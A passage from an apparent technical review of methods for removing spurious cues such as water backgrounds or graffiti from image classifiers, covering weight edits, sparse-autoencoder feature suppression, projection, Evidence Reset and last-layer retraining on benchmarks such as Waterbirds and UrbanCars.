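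−(‖*w*‖² − *wⱼ*² + 1) / *wⱼ*,

where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squares of all the class's weights. This makes the class's decision boundary perpendicular to its old position. If the weights are 2, 1 and 1, the first becomes −(6 − 4 + 1)/2 = −1.5. The full edit therefore does more than delete the cue's contribution, because a neuron that counted in favour of the class now counts against it. A setting *r* between 0 and 1 mixes the old and new weights. With *r* = 0.2, the weight becomes 0.2 × (−1.5) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.3.

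This small edit raised worst-group accuracy from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds, from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA, and from 62.1% to 78.3% on MetaShift. Hakemi and colleagues choose *r* by watching when the worst group changes, which requires images sorted into groups, even though they describe the method as needing no group labels. For CelebA, they also trained the copy with gender labels on all 202,599 images, including the test set.

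The edit also requires a neuron that responds to little besides the cue. In a network that classified digits as odd or even, the same method could make the network fail on almost any single digit without reducing its accuracy on the others. It could not do this for 3, probably because an 8 contains all the features of a 3.

### Sparse features and the tower

A cue often involves many neurons, each of which also serves other purposes. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a network's activity as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Its encoder converts the activity into feature strengths, and its decoder converts them back. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the total strength of the features, and the second penalty keeps most features near zero.

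Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used such features to guide changes to the last layer. The main experiments used a ResNet-18 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. After choosing a feature, the method changes the weight from neuron *j* to class *i* to

*w*′ᵢⱼ = *w*ᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 ± α|*c*ⱼ|),

where *c*ⱼ is the decoder's weight from the feature to neuron *j*, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign suppresses the feature and the plus sign enhances it. Because the formula uses the size of *c*ⱼ, suppression weakens every neuron that the feature involves, along with anything else those neurons represent.

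One feature responded to tower-like shapes in photographs of churches and of old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on "petrol pump", left accuracy on "church" largely unchanged and slightly raised accuracy on "chain saw". Enhancing it raised accuracy on "petrol pump" and slightly lowered accuracy on "chain saw".

The factor in the formula is the same for all classes, so these differences must come from how each class uses the neurons. The invented figures below illustrate this for an edit that multiplies the tower neurons' weights by 0.2.

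| Image | From tower neurons | From other neurons | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Petrol pump | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Chain saw | −1 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |

If the strongest competing class has a logit of 2.5, the classifier now misclassifies the petrol pump. It still classifies the church correctly because it has other evidence, such as steeples and stained glass. The chain saw logit rises because its negative weight has also shrunk.

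Flovik attributes the chain saw result to a spurious negative correlation between towers and chain saws. But suppression also lowers the "petrol pump" logit on photographs of chain saws, so the network might now correctly classify chain saws it had mistaken for pumps, even if towers never counted against "chain saw". Enhancement would have the opposite effect, so both explanations fit the symmetric results. Comparing the chain saw logits before and after the edit would distinguish between them.

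SALVE also estimates how much a class depends on a feature, by finding the α at which the neurons' total contribution to the logit reaches zero. For weak edits this is roughly

α_crit ≈ *z*ᵢ / Σ over *j* of |*c*ⱼ|*w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ,

where *x*ⱼ is the activity of neuron *j* and *z*ᵢ is the logit without its constant. A low value means that a small edit is enough to remove the evidence for the class. The classifier usually starts making errors earlier, as soon as another class's logit is higher.

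Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other classes. A rank-one edit and a temporary change to the network's activity did equally well, so SALVE's advantage lies less in accuracy than in the control it offers over individual features. The separation was worse on CIFAR-100, where one feature responded to babies, boys and girls. It also depended on the batch size used to train the classifier. With batches of 8 to 16 images, suppression could disable every Imagenette class, but with batches of 64 to 128 it could fully disable only some of them. Flovik did not test the method on Waterbirds or a similar benchmark, so its effect on worst-group accuracy is unknown.

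### Editing without images

The methods so far all use images to find what to edit. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, find it in the weights of CLIP's attention heads. Each head has a matrix that determines what information it reads from one patch and writes to another. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions, one for reading and one for writing, and gives each pair a strength. The researchers describe each direction with a short weighted list of phrases encoded by CLIP's text encoder. To suppress a background concept, they set the strength of the matching pair to zero, which changes the weights permanently and requires no training.

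In the vision transformer studied, each head has 64 such pairs, so the edit can be much finer than switching off a whole head. But a pair may still cover several concepts. The phrases for one direction include "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Setting that pair's strength to zero would weaken the features for both clothes and trees, even if only the trees were spurious.

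### Parts, roles and combinations

The edits differ in where they act and in how many classes they affect.

| Edit | Where it acts | What it changes | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | One layer, usually a late one | What a concept counts as | All |
| Gentile and colleagues | Attention heads in CLIP | Whether a head passes a concept on | All |
| SpuFix | Last layer | A cue's support for a class | Chosen class |
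| Hakemi and colleagues | Last layer | One neuron's weight for a class | Chosen class |
| SALVE | Last layer | The weights of all neurons that a feature involves | All, depending on how much they use these neurons |

The first two can target a part, such as snow, wherever it appears. SpuFix and the single-weight edit can target a part's role in one class, which is safer for a part like water that appears in both "otter" and "lakeshore". SALVE falls in between because it targets a feature but affects each class differently.

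Last-layer edits may come too late to remove a cue completely. *Inference Dynamics* measures how much of a cue's effect can be undone at each layer, using pairs of images with and without the cue. At a given layer, it replaces the activity at the cue's position with the activity from the image without the cue. For example, if a logit is 6 with the cue and 2 without it, a replacement that lowers the logit from 6 to 2.4 undoes 90% of the cue's effect. The replacement undoes most of the effect in early layers but little in later ones, because by then the cue's influence has spread to other positions. Last-layer edits may still work after this spread, since they act on features regardless of where they come from. But they will fail if the cue has already changed the features that represent the object, as when water raises the activity of a beak feature.

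An accidental combination, such as "red" and "city" for "bus", is harder to target. The last layer only adds up weighted features, so an edit there can remove the interaction only by weakening features that already encode it. If one neuron responds only to red vehicles in cities, setting its weight for "bus" to zero would remove the interaction and leave the separate effects of "red" and "city" intact. If the interaction is spread over neurons that also respond to red or to cities alone, the edit will weaken those separate effects too.

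Rank-one edits to earlier layers have a similar limit. One of Santurkar and colleagues' examples is a wooden wheel, which combines a material and an object in one place. The size of the change, *d*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*, is additive in the key, so if the key for a wooden wheel is a "wood" key plus a "wheel" key, the change for wooden wheels is the sum of the changes for wood and for wheels. Such an edit cannot change the weighted sums for wooden wheels without also changing those for wooden tables or rubber wheels, unless an earlier layer has already given wooden wheels a direction of their own. Red and city pose a further difficulty because the vehicle and the buildings occupy different positions, and a key at one position contains both only if earlier layers have combined them.

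## Suppressing features while the network runs

The edits in the previous section are permanent and apply the same rule to every image. Researchers can instead leave the weights alone, run the network up to a chosen layer, change the activity there, and pass the result to the later layers. This kind of correction is easy to switch off and can differ from one image to the next.

### Removing a direction

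The simplest intervention is a *projection*. It assumes that a concept, such as a water background, corresponds to one direction in the network's activity. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, give the formula for a common version called P-ClArC:

new activity = *a* − *v* × *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*),

where *a* is the activity for the current image, *v* is the concept's direction (with length 1), and *z* is the average activity over images without the concept. The number *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*) measures how far the image lies from that average along the direction. The projection sets this distance to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged.

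Researchers estimate *v* by comparing images with and without the concept, and biased data can distort the estimate. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, one for water in the background and one for a bird that looks like a waterbird, each either 0 or 1. A biased classifier adds them to get its "waterbird" score. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of images with water backgrounds show waterbirds, compared with less than 2% of those with land backgrounds. The average activity on water therefore differs from the average on land by about (1, 0.84), so the estimated "water" direction points towards the bird almost as much as towards the water. Scaled to length 1, it is roughly (0.8, 0.6). The table compares removing this estimate with removing the true direction, taking *z* as (0, 0).

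| Image | Activity | Original score | After removing (1, 0) | After removing (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Waterbird on land | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Landbird on water | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −0.12 |
| Landbird on land | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the true direction leaves a score that depends only on the bird. Projecting out the estimate instead removes most of the useful evidence along with the background. The bird then contributes 0.16 instead of 1, and water counts slightly against "waterbird".

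*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege et al., 2023) avoids this by fitting two linear classifiers to the activity at the same time, one for the spurious concept and one for the label, and requiring their directions to be perpendicular. If they were fitted separately, the directions would lean towards each other, because in biased data each concept helps to predict the other. The constraint pushes them apart, in this example to (1, 0) and (0, 1). Repeating the step gives each concept several directions, which together form a *subspace*, and the method then projects out only the spurious subspace. It did better than earlier concept-removal methods on Waterbirds and CelebA.

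The constraint is correct only if the network represents the two concepts in perpendicular directions. If water raises the activity of some neurons that respond to webbed feet, no perpendicular pair of directions can match both concepts. Bareeva and colleagues found that the directions of spurious cues often correlate strongly with those of other concepts.

They also checked how well estimated directions match the real effect of a cue. They made pairs of images that differ only in an added green box (next to a computer-generated bird) or an added light reflection (on a photograph of a skin lesion), and recorded how the activity of a ResNet-18 changed. They compared this change with each estimated direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For the green box, a linear classifier trained on ordinary images gave a direction with a similarity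 of 0.04. A direction based on how activity differs between images with and without the box scored 0.56, or 0.82 when computed from matched pairs. For the reflection, the three figures were 0.33, 0.47 and 0.62. Even matched pairs don't isolate the cue perfectly, because the green box sometimes covers the bird's beak.

Projection also requires someone to label which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared P-ClArC, Group DRO, last-layer retraining and two other methods, using little data and very strong spurious correlations. All but one of the methods needed such labels. An automatic labelling tool struggled with complex cues and very small groups, and the validation sets contained too few images from the rare groups to choose settings reliably. The method that didn't need these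 labels, which adds edited copies of images to the training set, was the most consistently effective.

### Graffiti in the freight-car circuit

Sparse autoencoders find features without concept labels, and these features can serve as smaller targets for suppression. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* trained one autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer of three vision transformers. Each autoencoder keeps only the most active features for a patch and sets the rest to zero. The researchers annotated 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total. In blind ratings, they and 16 participants from outside the field found the features easier to interpret than single neurons at every layer.

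The team then traced how features in one layer contribute to features in the next. They estimate the importance of a link from an earlier feature *u* to a later feature *d* as

(rise in the logit per unit of *d*) × (rise in *d* per unit of *u*) × (*u* − *u*′),

where *u*′ is the median activity of *u* over the dataset. Suppose that a graffiti feature exceeds its median by 2, that each unit of it raises a "freight car" feature by 0.5, and that each unit of that feature raises the logit by 3. The link then has an importance of 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. The search starts in the last layer with the few features that matter most for the class. It then keeps the features in the layer before with the strongest links to those, and works back to the first layer in the same way.

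The circuit for "Granny Smith" shows how a composite feature forms. In layers 0 to 5, the important features respond to green. A detector for round shapes appears in layer 6 and one for round fruits in layer 8. A feature in layer 9 combines colour and shape and responds only to Granny Smith apples.

In the circuit for "freight car", the main feature in the final layer draws on the container, wheel and graffiti features in the previous layer, though graffiti is irrelevant to the class. The circuit doesn't show whether these three features interact, because the estimate is a linear approximation, like the one in the activation atlas. The estimate also ignores how the parts are arranged, because the method averages each feature over all patches.

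In tests on 1,500 images, circuits from the ordinary vision transformer preserved 94% of the class's logit on average, compared with 61% for circuits made of neurons. But when the researchers ablated a circuit's features in one layer, the activity of its later features fell by only about 55%, compared with 36% for random circuits. The circuits therefore leave out much of the input to their later features.

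The researchers chose seven ImageNet classes in which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found a spurious cue. For each class, they examined the circuit of one image containing the cue, identified the spurious feature and ablated it. Their separation score, shown in the table, measures how well a network ranks photographs of the object above photographs of the cue alone.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Separation score, seven classes |
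|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| Spurious feature ablated | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

Ablating a feature found in one image achieved about four fifths of the improvement from SpuFix, which analyses all the training images of a class. This suggests that the network uses the same graffiti feature for most freight cars. However, the test covered only seven classes with known cues, which is a small and favourable sample. The drop in accuracy corresponds to about 50 test images, the number in a single class, so accuracy could have fallen severely in one class that needs the ablated feature.

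### Finding background features automatically

In the freight-car study, a person had to recognise graffiti as the spurious part. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, try to automate this step with a *cross-layer transcoder*. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input to each of the network's MLP blocks and learns to predict the block's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones. Its weights are the same for every image, so the researchers can use them to calculate how strongly one feature feeds into another. They multiply this strength by how often the two features are active together, because features that never occur together can have a large weight between them by accident.

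The result was checked by replacing the ten most important earlier features for a class with their average values. Over 50 ImageNet classes, this lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%, while replacing random features caused no drop. Accuracy fell only to 48% when the ten features were chosen by weight alone, and to 50% when they were chosen by joint activity alone.

Chen and colleagues call a feature spurious if it is strongly linked to a class but rarely active in images of that class from three datasets. The rule picks out graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", as Neuhaus and colleagues had done by hand. But it would miss a cue that almost always appears with the object. If nearly all photographs of monarch butterflies in all three datasets show flowers, the rule would count flowers as a genuine part. It could also label a genuine part as spurious if photographs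 seldom show it.

For Waterbirds, they used a simpler procedure with a linear classifier trained on CLIP's output. They found one circuit from training images with water backgrounds and another from training images with land backgrounds. They assumed that features in both circuits represent the bird and that features in only one represent the background, so they replaced the background features with their average values. The table shows accuracy on the two groups they report.

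| Intervention | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Concepts removed from CLIP's final output, chosen by hand | 97% | 60% |
| Same procedure with a sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| Same number of random active features | 100% | 22% |
| Concept circuits | 95% | 71% |

Ablating random active features makes the classifier favour "landbird", so the improvement to 71% depends on choosing the right features. However, both groups in the table have land backgrounds. Removing land features could raise the "waterbird" score of every bird, which would help waterbirds on land and might harm landbirds on water. Results for landbirds on water would show whether this happened.

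The assumption about shared features has the same weakness as the estimated direction in the two-number example. Most training images with water show waterbirds, so a feature for webbed feet could appear only in the water circuit, and the procedure would then remove it as background. The large gain for waterbirds on land suggests that this was not a serious problem here, but building the two circuits from balanced sets of images would be safer.

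Gentile and colleagues reached a similar level with their weight edit, which switches off individual pairs of directions in CLIP's attention heads. A language model identified the pairs that concerned the background, based on the phrases attached to each pair. Setting the strengths of those pairs to zero raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.9% to 70.6% and overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%. Switching off whole heads gave 68.0% and 81.8%, so the finer edit helped only a little more. Switching off random pairs slightly lowered both figures. The similarity to Chen and colleagues' result is probably a coincidence, since Gentile and colleagues used a larger version of CLIP and classified birds by matching images to text, without training a classifier.

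### Stripes on a hurdle and on a zebra

All the interventions so far remove a feature from every image, which causes problems if the feature is spurious for one class and genuine for another. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises horses partly by the hurdles they jump over. Hurdle poles are often striped, so the direction for "hurdle" overlaps with the one for "stripes". Removing the hurdle direction makes the horse score more reliable but also weakens the classifier's response to stripes, the main evidence that distinguishes a zebra from a horse.

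Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a zebra a "horse" logit of 4 and a "zebra" logit of 5, of which 3 points come from stripes. If the projection removes two thirds of the stripe activity, the "zebra" logit falls to 3 and the classifier outputs "horse".

Bareeva and colleagues therefore apply the correction only under certain conditions. The network first processes the image as usual. A rule then determines which cues, if any, to remove, and the later layers run again from the corrected activity. In the simplest version, the rule depends on the predicted class. For example, the correction for hurdles applies when the network predicts "horse" but not when it predicts "zebra". Another version applies the correction when a separate detector finds the cue in the image. Other rules require both conditions, depend on how much the cue contributed to the prediction, or leave the decision to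 an expert.

Bareeva and colleagues tested the first two versions on computer-generated birds and on photographs of skin lesions. In one experiment, they added a green box to a third of the training images of one bird species and labelled those images as the other species, so the network learned to predict that other species whenever the box appeared. In another, up to ten different background objects appeared only with one of ten species. In the skin photographs, plasters, pen marks and reflections correlate with particular diagnoses. They report that conditional correction kept reliance on these cues low and did less damage to other predictions than a projection applied to every image.

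Each condition can fail in a different way. A rule based on the predicted class relies on a prediction that may be wrong. If a zebra jumps over a hurdle and the network first predicts "horse", the rule removes the hurdle direction along with some of the stripe information, which makes the mistake harder to correct. A rule based on a detector requires the detector to distinguish the cue from similar features, and a zebra's stripes might trigger the hurdle detector.

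Conditions could also help with accidental combinations, which the edits in the previous section could rarely target. In the example of buses and trucks, a rule could remove the direction for "city" only when the vehicle is red, leaving it available for all other images. The projection would have to happen before the network combines the two concepts. Bareeva and colleagues' conditions concern a single class or cue, so this use remains untested.

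### How long a cue stays removable

The choice of layer matters for all these methods. *Inference Dynamics* tests this by replacing the activity at a cue's position, one layer at a time, with the activity from a matched image without the cue. For Waterbirds, the researchers made the matched images by keeping each bird's pixels and replacing the background with one of the opposite type. For UrbanCars, they either replaced the background in the same way or erased the second object by restoring the scenery behind it. They kept only pairs in which the change lowered the logit of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5.

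Written as a formula, the replacement is

combined = (1 − *M*) × *h*⁺ + *M* × *h*⁻,

where *h*⁺ comes from the original image, *h*⁻ from the image without the cue, and *M* is 1 at the cue's position and 0 elsewhere. *Withdrawability* is the share of the cue's effect on the logit that this undoes:

*W* = (original logit − logit after replacement) / (original logit − logit without the cue).

A second score, *locality*, measures how much of the change in activity is still at the cue's original position. It is the size of the difference between *h*⁺ and *h*⁻ within that region, divided by the size of the difference over the whole layer. If the differences are 3 and 1 at two positions inside the region, and 0.5 at each of two positions outside it, the locality is 4/5, or 0.8.

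The invented figures below show how the scores might develop in a network with 12 layers.

| Layer | Locality *L* | Withdrawability *W* | (1 − *L*) × *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

At layer 5, the cue has begun to spread, but replacing its original region still undoes 90% of its effect. From layer 9 on, replacing that region undoes little of it. The paper calls this *lock-in* and defines its start as the first of three consecutive layers in which *W* is at most 0.2.

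In a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, 86 to 93% of the pairs reached lock-in, typically 57 to 66% of the way through the network. In 80 to 89% of the pairs that showed both changes, locality had fallen to half its initial value before lock-in began. This order depends partly on the thresholds, because a fall to one half is a weaker requirement than a fall to 0.2.

Some lock-in is unavoidable in a vision transformer. It usually predicts from an extra position, the *class token*, which collects information from the patches. The class token does not correspond to any part of the image, so the researchers never replace it. Once it contains information from the background, changing the patches cannot undo the effect, and *W* has to reach zero by the end. The informative result is therefore how early *W* reaches zero. The ResNet has no class token, and the background covers most of the image,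 so lock-in in the ResNet implies that much of the background's influence has moved into the few positions that contain the bird.

Several controls support the main pattern. Replacing random regions of the same size did not reproduce it. Enlarging the replaced region delayed lock-in but did not prevent it. Changing the replacement background for the same image shifted the start of lock-in by no more than a tenth of the network's depth in 60% of cases.

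### Resetting the cue's region

*Evidence Reset*, the correction method in the same paper, acts before lock-in. It adds two small networks, a selector and a reset module, to a classifier whose weights stay fixed. The selector takes the image and a mask marking the cue as input, and either selects a layer or leaves the network unchanged. If it selects a layer, the reset module deletes the activity at the cue's position in that layer and fills the gap using the surrounding activity.

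Both networks learn from the matched pairs. The selector's target is the layer before lock-in with the highest value of (1 − *L*) × *W*. In the table, this is layer 7, where the cue has spread but can still be removed. The reset module learns to reproduce the activity and prediction for the image without the cue, while a standard classification loss helps keep the predicted label correct. At test time, the method needs only the image and the mask, and it adds about 8% to the running time.

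The table shows results on Waterbirds, averaged over the two types of network. The cue residual measures how far the corrected prediction is from the prediction for the image without the cue. It is 0 if the two predictions are identical and 1 if they are as far apart as before the correction.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Cue residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.8% | 75.8% | 0.89 |
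| Group DRO | 95.0% | 91.0% | 0.64 |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced data | 96.1% | 89.8% | 0.61 |
| Background replaced in the image itself | 94.1% | 85.7% | 0.36 |
| Reset at the best single layer | 96.0% | 91.4% | 0.27 |
| Evidence Reset | 96.3% | 93.8% | 0.14 |
| Reset at the selector's target layer | 96.5% | 94.8% | 0.09 |

Choosing a layer for each image improved worst-group accuracy by 2.4 points over the best single layer. When all images were reset at the same depth in the ResNet, resets a tenth of the way through the network gave 87.6%, halfway through 90.3%, and near the end 81.9%. Even the late resets beat ordinary training, so lock-in weakens a correction but doesn't make it useless. Removing the option not to intervene, so that every image was reset, lowered accuracy on images with matching cues from 96.9% to 95.3%, averaged over Waterbirds and UrbanCars.

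The choice of matched images makes these results harder to interpret. For a waterbird on land, the image without the cue shows the same bird on water, where the classifier does best. The reset module may therefore help partly by supplying a favourable background, when it should only remove the unfavourable one. The opposite backgrounds could also explain why replacing the background in the image itself worked less well, since this moves every landbird pictured on land onto water.

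This objection applies less to tests on a nine-class version of ImageNet, because the matched images have randomly chosen backgrounds. On images with random backgrounds, Evidence Reset raised accuracy from 58.7% to 64.7% in the ResNet and from 62.5% to 68.2% in the transformer. The gains were nearly as large on images with the background blanked out. Some of the benefit therefore comes from removing the cue, though the improvement is much smaller than on Waterbirds.

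The main practical limitation is the need for a mask. For Waterbirds, the mask comes from an exact outline of the bird, which ordinary photographs lack. In a separate experiment on mask errors, worst-group accuracy with exact masks was 85.4%. This is lower than in the main comparison, so only the differences within the experiment are informative. A mask that is somewhat too large was safer than one with gaps. Accuracy fell to 70.7% when holes in the mask left out 40% of the background, but only to 80.9% when the mask was enlarged by up to 40% and covered part of the bird.

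### Removing two cues at once

UrbanCars allows tests of Evidence Reset on two cues in the same image. The table shows results for single resets, a joint reset of both regions at one layer, and two resets in sequence, each at its own layer. The residuals measure how much of the effect of the background, the object or both remains.

| Reset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Background residual | Object residual | Joint residual |
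|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 47.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Background only | 94.6% | 68.1% | 0.16 | 1.05 | 0.55 |
| Object only | 94.5% | 65.8% | 1.04 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Both, at one layer | 94.2% | 78.3% | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Background, then object | 94.4% | 80.1% | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Object, then background | 94.3% | 79.2% | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The paper's main comparison also lists a worst-group accuracy of 77.3% for Evidence Reset on UrbanCars. That figure matches the average of tests that grouped the images by one cue at a time, so it is not comparable with the eight-group results in this table.

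Resetting one cue increased the residual of the other to 1.05 or 1.04, which the paper interprets as a greater relative contribution from the remaining cue. This resembles the Whac-A-Mole result, but the effect is tiny, with a standard deviation of 0.03 over three runs. The classifier's weights were also fixed, so it could not have learned to rely more on the other cue.

Resetting both cues worked much better than resetting either one alone, and average accuracy hardly changed. Resetting each cue in a separate layer added another 1 to 2 points over resetting them jointly. The researchers suggest resetting the background first because it affects more of the network's activity, and affects it earlier. That order improved results by only 0.9 points, which is about as large as the variation between runs.

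## What the interventions show about the learned structure

Evidence Reset corrected many errors without changing the classifier's weights, so the classifier must already have contained usable information about the bird. If a biased classifier's features represent the object well, changing how the last layer weighs them may be enough to repair it. Otherwise, the earlier layers need more training too.

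### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They trained another network on birds cut out and placed on a plain grey background. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images with and without backgrounds.

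| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on plain grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Strengthening the correlation between background and bird type in training greatly reduces accuracy on images with backgrounds but has almost no effect once the backgrounds are removed. Even the network trained without any exceptions to the correlation could distinguish the birds without them. The network in the last row could not have learned from its training images that water goes with waterbirds, yet backgrounds reduced its accuracy about as much as they did for the network in the second row. Low worst-group accuracy therefore does not prove that a network has learned the correlation, since unfamiliar backgrounds can also cause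 errors.

All four networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may have supplied the bird features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained other networks from scratch on Dominoes images, which have a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half (another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck). When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on it completely and got 0% accuracy in the worst group. The researchers then fitted a new linear classifier to the networks' final features, using images in which the top digit no longer predicted the label. This classifier recognised the bottom half well when it showed a digit or clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck. When the top digit had matched the label in only 95% or 99% of the training images, the new classifier worked well for all three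 kinds of object.

Last-layer retraining, included in earlier tables for comparison, uses the same step to repair the classifier. It keeps the trained network unchanged up to the final hidden layer and fits a new last layer to a small held-out set with equal numbers of images from every group. A large weight on a lake feature no longer lowers the loss on these images, so the new layer relies mainly on bird features.

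Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether training methods designed for rare groups produce better features than ordinary training. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with Group DRO. With a new last layer on each network, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across four image tasks and two text tasks, none of the specialized methods led ordinary training by more than one or two points once the last layer was replaced. Group DRO seems to help mostly by weighting the features better, which may be why edits to a few last-layer weights also worked well on Waterbirds.

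Architecture and pretraining affected the quality of the features much more than the training method did. With a stronger pretrained network, ordinary training followed by fitting a new last layer reached 97% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds and 92% in CelebA.

These results depend on which images are used to train the new layer. In Roder and Schweighofer's tests, last-layer retraining failed when they removed every image with a mismatched background. The new layer also corrects only for cues that the balanced set separates from the label, so a second cue can remain, as in the Whac-A-Mole experiment.

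Networks trained from scratch on few combinations may lack good features. In their 2025 experiments with pairs of concepts, Uselis and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to the final features, using images of all combinations. When training had covered less than about 10% of the combinations, these classifiers were less than 80% accurate. When it had covered a quarter to three quarters, they were almost perfect, but the network's own predictions on unseen combinations were only 60 to 80% accurate. The features therefore contained the needed information, but the network's last layer used it incorrectly. Correcting the last layer with balanced data may require images of every combination, which is feasible for the four groups of Waterbirds but not for dozens of attributes.

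### Untangling the bird from the background

If the last layer can learn to ignore the background, it might also be possible to find the background neurons and delete them. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried this on Waterbirds in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*. They froze three pretrained networks and trained only a linear classifier on the final features. They scored each neuron by the average effect of the bird's pixels on it minus the average effect of the background's pixels, and kept the neurons with the highest scores.

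This helped with two of the networks, ResNet-50 and RegNetY, but not with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. Most of DINOv2's neurons seemed to respond to both bird and background. One would expect such mixing from the loss of local control with depth, in which the background's influence spreads to the positions that contain the bird.

Combining neurons can separate features that each neuron mixes. If one neuron's activity is bird + water and another's is bird − water, deleting either leaves a neuron that depends on water, but adding the two gives twice the bird signal and no water signal. Darbinyan and colleagues looked for such combinations with a linear autoencoder, which rewrites the features as three lists of numbers. Training pushes the first list to predict the bird, the second to predict the background, and all three together to reconstruct the original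 features. A further penalty discourages statistical dependence between the first two lists. Because bird and background are correlated in the original data, this penalty would have removed information about both, so they repeated images from the rare groups until all groups were equally common.

The results for ResNet-50 were as follows.

| Input to the linear classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
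|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 83.1% | 60.2% |
| 100 neurons that respond most to the bird | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| The autoencoder's bird list | 91.2% | 78.7% |
| 20 main directions of the bird list | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| All neurons, trained on balanced backgrounds | 92.3% | 82.9% |

The autoencoder nearly closes the gap to the last row, which the researchers treat as an upper bound. The autoencoder adds no information, since a linear classifier on its output is still a linear classifier on the original neurons. The bird and its background were entangled in the neurons, but different directions could largely separate them, though finding those directions required background labels. Taking the 20 main directions of the original features, which needs no labels, lowered worst-group accuracy to 51.3%, because the background accounts for much of the variation.

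### When embeddings are sums

A network's final list of features for an image is called its *embedding*. Embeddings are *linearly factored* if each concept value has its own vector and the embedding of any combination is the sum of the vectors for its parts:

embedding(waterbird, land) = *u*(waterbird) + *u*(land).

They are also *orthogonal across concepts* if changing one concept moves the embedding in a direction perpendicular to the direction it moves when any other concept changes. For example, replacing a landbird with a waterbird would move the embedding at right angles to the direction it moves when the background changes from land to water.

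Even when an embedding is the sum of a bird part and a background part, ordinary training can fail to handle a combination missing from the training data. In the invented example below, a landbird on land has the embedding (0, 0), and a water background adds (2, 0). Changing the bird to a waterbird adds (1, 1) in the slanted version and (0, 1) in the perpendicular one. The linear classifier trains on every group except waterbirds on land. When a linear classifier can separate its training classes perfectly, gradient descent, the usual training procedure, approaches the boundary with the widest margin between them. Here that boundary is *x* + *y* = 3 in the slanted version and *y* = 0.5 in the perpendicular one.

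| Group | Slanted embedding | *x* + *y* | Perpendicular embedding | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Landbird on water | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | (3, 1) | 4 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Waterbird on land (missing) | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The classifier gets all four groups right when the vectors are perpendicular, but mistakes the waterbird on land for a landbird when they are slanted. The slanted embedding still contains the information needed to classify all four groups, because *y* alone separates the birds there too. If training included waterbirds on land, the widest margin would again be at *y* = 0.5, and last-layer retraining takes advantage of this.

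Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved a general result of this kind. They consider *k* concepts with two values each, an encoder that does not change, and linear classifiers trained on its embeddings by gradient descent with the usual classification loss. The training set may be any selection of 2^(*k*−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. Alternatively, it may be any one combination together with the *k* others that differ from it in a single concept. For bird and background, both options mean three of the four groups. The theorem makes three demands:

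1. The classifiers can represent every combination of concept values.
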